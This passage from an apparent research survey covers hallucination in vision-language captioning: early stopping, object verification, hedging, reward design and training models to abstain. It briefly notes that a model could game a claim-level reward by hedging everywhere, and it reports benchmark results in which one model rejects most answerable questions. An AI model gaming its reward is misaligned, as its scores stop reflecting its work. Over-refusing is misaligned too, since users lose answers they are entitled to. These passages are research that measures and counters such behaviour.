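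Confidence falls over a typical caption, but only on average. In the four models that Wang and Lai tested, 3 to 8 percent of object mentions in the first third of a caption were hallucinated, compared with 21 to 41 percent in the last third. Most late mentions were still real, so cutting off the last third would remove more real objects than hallucinated ones. Selective EOS Supervision was more selective than that. Only 28 percent of the objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped after this training were real, though the training also changed the wording of the captions.

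Deciding which objects to leave out also becomes harder late in a caption. Wang and Lai applied one fixed threshold to the models' answers alone, which rejected 35 percent of all mentions. It rejected 5 to 18 percent of the real objects in the first fifth of the captions and 30 to 50 percent in the last fifth. The answers also separated real from absent objects less well at the end. Late objects are probably smaller or partly hidden, so the model is less sure of them even when they are present. Still, losing up to half of the real objects in the last fifth is better than stopping before it and losing them all.

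The order in which a model describes things also depends on the request. Chen and colleagues asked models to describe the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see things first and the prominent ones afterwards, as someone who can't see the picture might want. LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions, and the two attention-based detectors performed at near-chance levels. Stopping such a description early would keep the least reliable part and cut the most reliable.

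Even so, stopping may be good enough for a developer who can accept losing some real detail. An EOS bias needs no extra questions, list of objects or repairs to half-written sentences, and it takes less computation than finishing the caption. It also removes doubtful colours, positions and actions along with the objects, whereas CLOSE checks only objects. CLOSE needs three to seven questions per image on average, and it took 7 to 20 percent longer than ordinary writing on COCO and 14 to 50 percent longer on AMBER. Stopping suits models that describe things in roughly falling order of confidence. Qwen3-VL-8B seems to do this less than LLaVA, since position alone predicts Qwen's errors poorly.

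The altered-image experiments suggest that the EOS token responds to how complete a description is, which is different from how reliable the next sentence would be. A stopping rule could combine the two by letting the model draft its next sentence, asking it about each object in the draft, and ending the description if no object passes. This would work when nothing reliable remains to be said, but it would still stop too soon if an unreliable sentence came before a reliable one.

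### Saying that a detail is uncertain

A model could also mention the handbag but mark it as doubtful, as Zhai and colleagues' model does with brackets. The reader then gets a detail that has a 40 percent chance of being true, without mistaking it for something the model observed.

Ordinary wording can do the same, but it doesn't always help. In one of Wang and Lai's examples, Qwen3-VL-8B describes a small black appliance as "possibly a coffee maker or toaster". Neither is in the picture, and CHAIR counts the toaster as a hallucination despite the hedge. When CLOSE rejected the word, the model wrote "blender" instead, which was also wrong. "A small black appliance" would have been better, because it keeps what the model can make out and drops the guess. KnowAda teaches models this kind of rewording through their training captions.

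A hedge is useful only if it reflects the model's actual confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to train text-only models to do this, by converting a confidence value for each statement into a matching phrase and adding it to the training answers without changing what they assert. CLOSE's yes probability could supply the confidence value for image descriptions, after an adjustment for each model's scale. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that people differ substantially in how much doubt they read into the same words.

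Hedges can also blur the difference between a guess about an object ("possibly a handbag") and a limit of the view ("the object on the chair is too small to identify"). *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) makes this distinction when collecting hedging phrases from radiologists' reports. It leaves out "difficult to assess" because the phrase concerns what the reader can see in the image rather than doubt about a finding.

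Training can encourage too much hedging if it rewards only the absence of errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* rewards captions claim by claim: a judge compares the model's caption with a reference, checks each difference against the image and records false claims separately from missing facts. A model could score well here by writing "possibly" everywhere. The judge therefore counts a hedge as an error if the image settles the matter, and a separate penalty multiplies the reward by

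$$e^{-c \max(0,\; n - n_0)}$$

where $n$ is the number of vague phrases, $n_0$ is an allowance that depends on length, and $c$ sets the strength. With $c = 0.1$ and an allowance of two, for example, a caption with five such phrases would keep 74 percent of its reward.

Judging claims one at a time makes the trade-off between errors and omissions easier to adjust but doesn't remove it. In tests without the hedging penalty, heavier weights on severe errors reduced hallucinations from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption but raised missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92.

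### Training a model to say that it can't tell

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tests whether newer models indicate when a photograph doesn't show enough to answer a question. Its benchmark, VAD-R, has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, and half of the questions are unanswerable, mostly because the relevant part of the picture is too small or hidden. A filter removed questions whose wording gave the answer away.

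Each model first received only the image and the question. In a separate test, it had to say whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image. The results for some of the 11 models, in percent, were:

| Model | Declines unanswerable questions unprompted | Recognises unanswerable questions when asked | Recognises answerable questions when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7 | 49.7 | 76.2 |
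| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3 | 96.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5 | 96.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6 | 98.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9 | 89.4 | 90.1 |

Recent models are far better than LLaVA at recognising an unanswerable question when asked to, but they rarely decline to answer one unprompted. Claude-Haiku-4.5's high score in the middle column overstates its ability to recognise unanswerable questions, because it also rejected most of the answerable ones. The three commercial models here are the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, so the strongest current models may do better.

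Asking a model to judge whether a question is answerable could itself create the signal. To rule this out, He and Chen read the activations of Qwen2.5-VL just before it answered questions it had not been asked to judge. In the 7B version, a simple linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an F1 of about 92 percent. A direction in the activations that they had found using explicit judgments also separated these questions, with an AUROC of 0.94. The signal is evidently present even when the model is not asked for a judgment, but it hardly affects the answer.

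Their training method, Rep2Act, makes the model commit to a decision first. It writes a single token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then its reasoning, then an answer or an explanation of what the image doesn't show. One part of the loss widens the gap between the two tokens' logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - s\,(z_A - z_U)\big)$$

Here $s$ is $+1$ for answerable questions and $-1$ for unanswerable ones, and He and Chen set $\gamma$ to 1. If an unanswerable question gives logits of 2.0 for A and 1.6 for U, this part of the loss is 1.4. It reaches zero only when the logit for U is at least 1 higher than the logit for A. Another part of the loss trains the model to continue in line with its decision.

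On VAD-R, this raised the share of questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right to answer or decline from 59 to 89 percent, counting any attempt at an answerable question, even a wrong one. Accuracy on three ordinary visual benchmarks fell by no more than 0.64 points. The decision token matters. When He and Chen trained the 3B version on short answers and refusals without it, the model declined only 28 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 86 percent under Rep2Act.

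The skill transferred poorly to other kinds of questions. On TUBench, which includes geometry problems, tables and code, the 3B model's correct decisions rose only from 53 to 57 percent, where guessing would give about 50. On UNK-VQA, which alters photographs and questions, they rose from 51 to 55 percent. The gain was larger with TUBench's own prompts, where F1 for unanswerable questions rose from 30 to 53 percent. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) also found that models refused unreliably on spatial questions. Some declined often, but frequently when they should have answered, while others declined rarely and missed most of the cases where they should have declined. When objects were hidden from view, no model scored above 55 percent on both precision and recall.

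Declining a question is also easier to define than leaving a detail out of a description. A question about the number on a distant sign requires a response about that number, whereas a model writing a description can leave the sign out. VAD-R labels a question unanswerable if no viewer could answer it from the photograph. A model usually reaches its own perceptual limit sooner, at details that a person or a stronger model could make out. Training on VAD-R's labels alone would still encourage a weak model to answer questions about those details. Teaching a model its own limit would require labels based on what that model gets wrong, like those from KnowAda's repeated questions.
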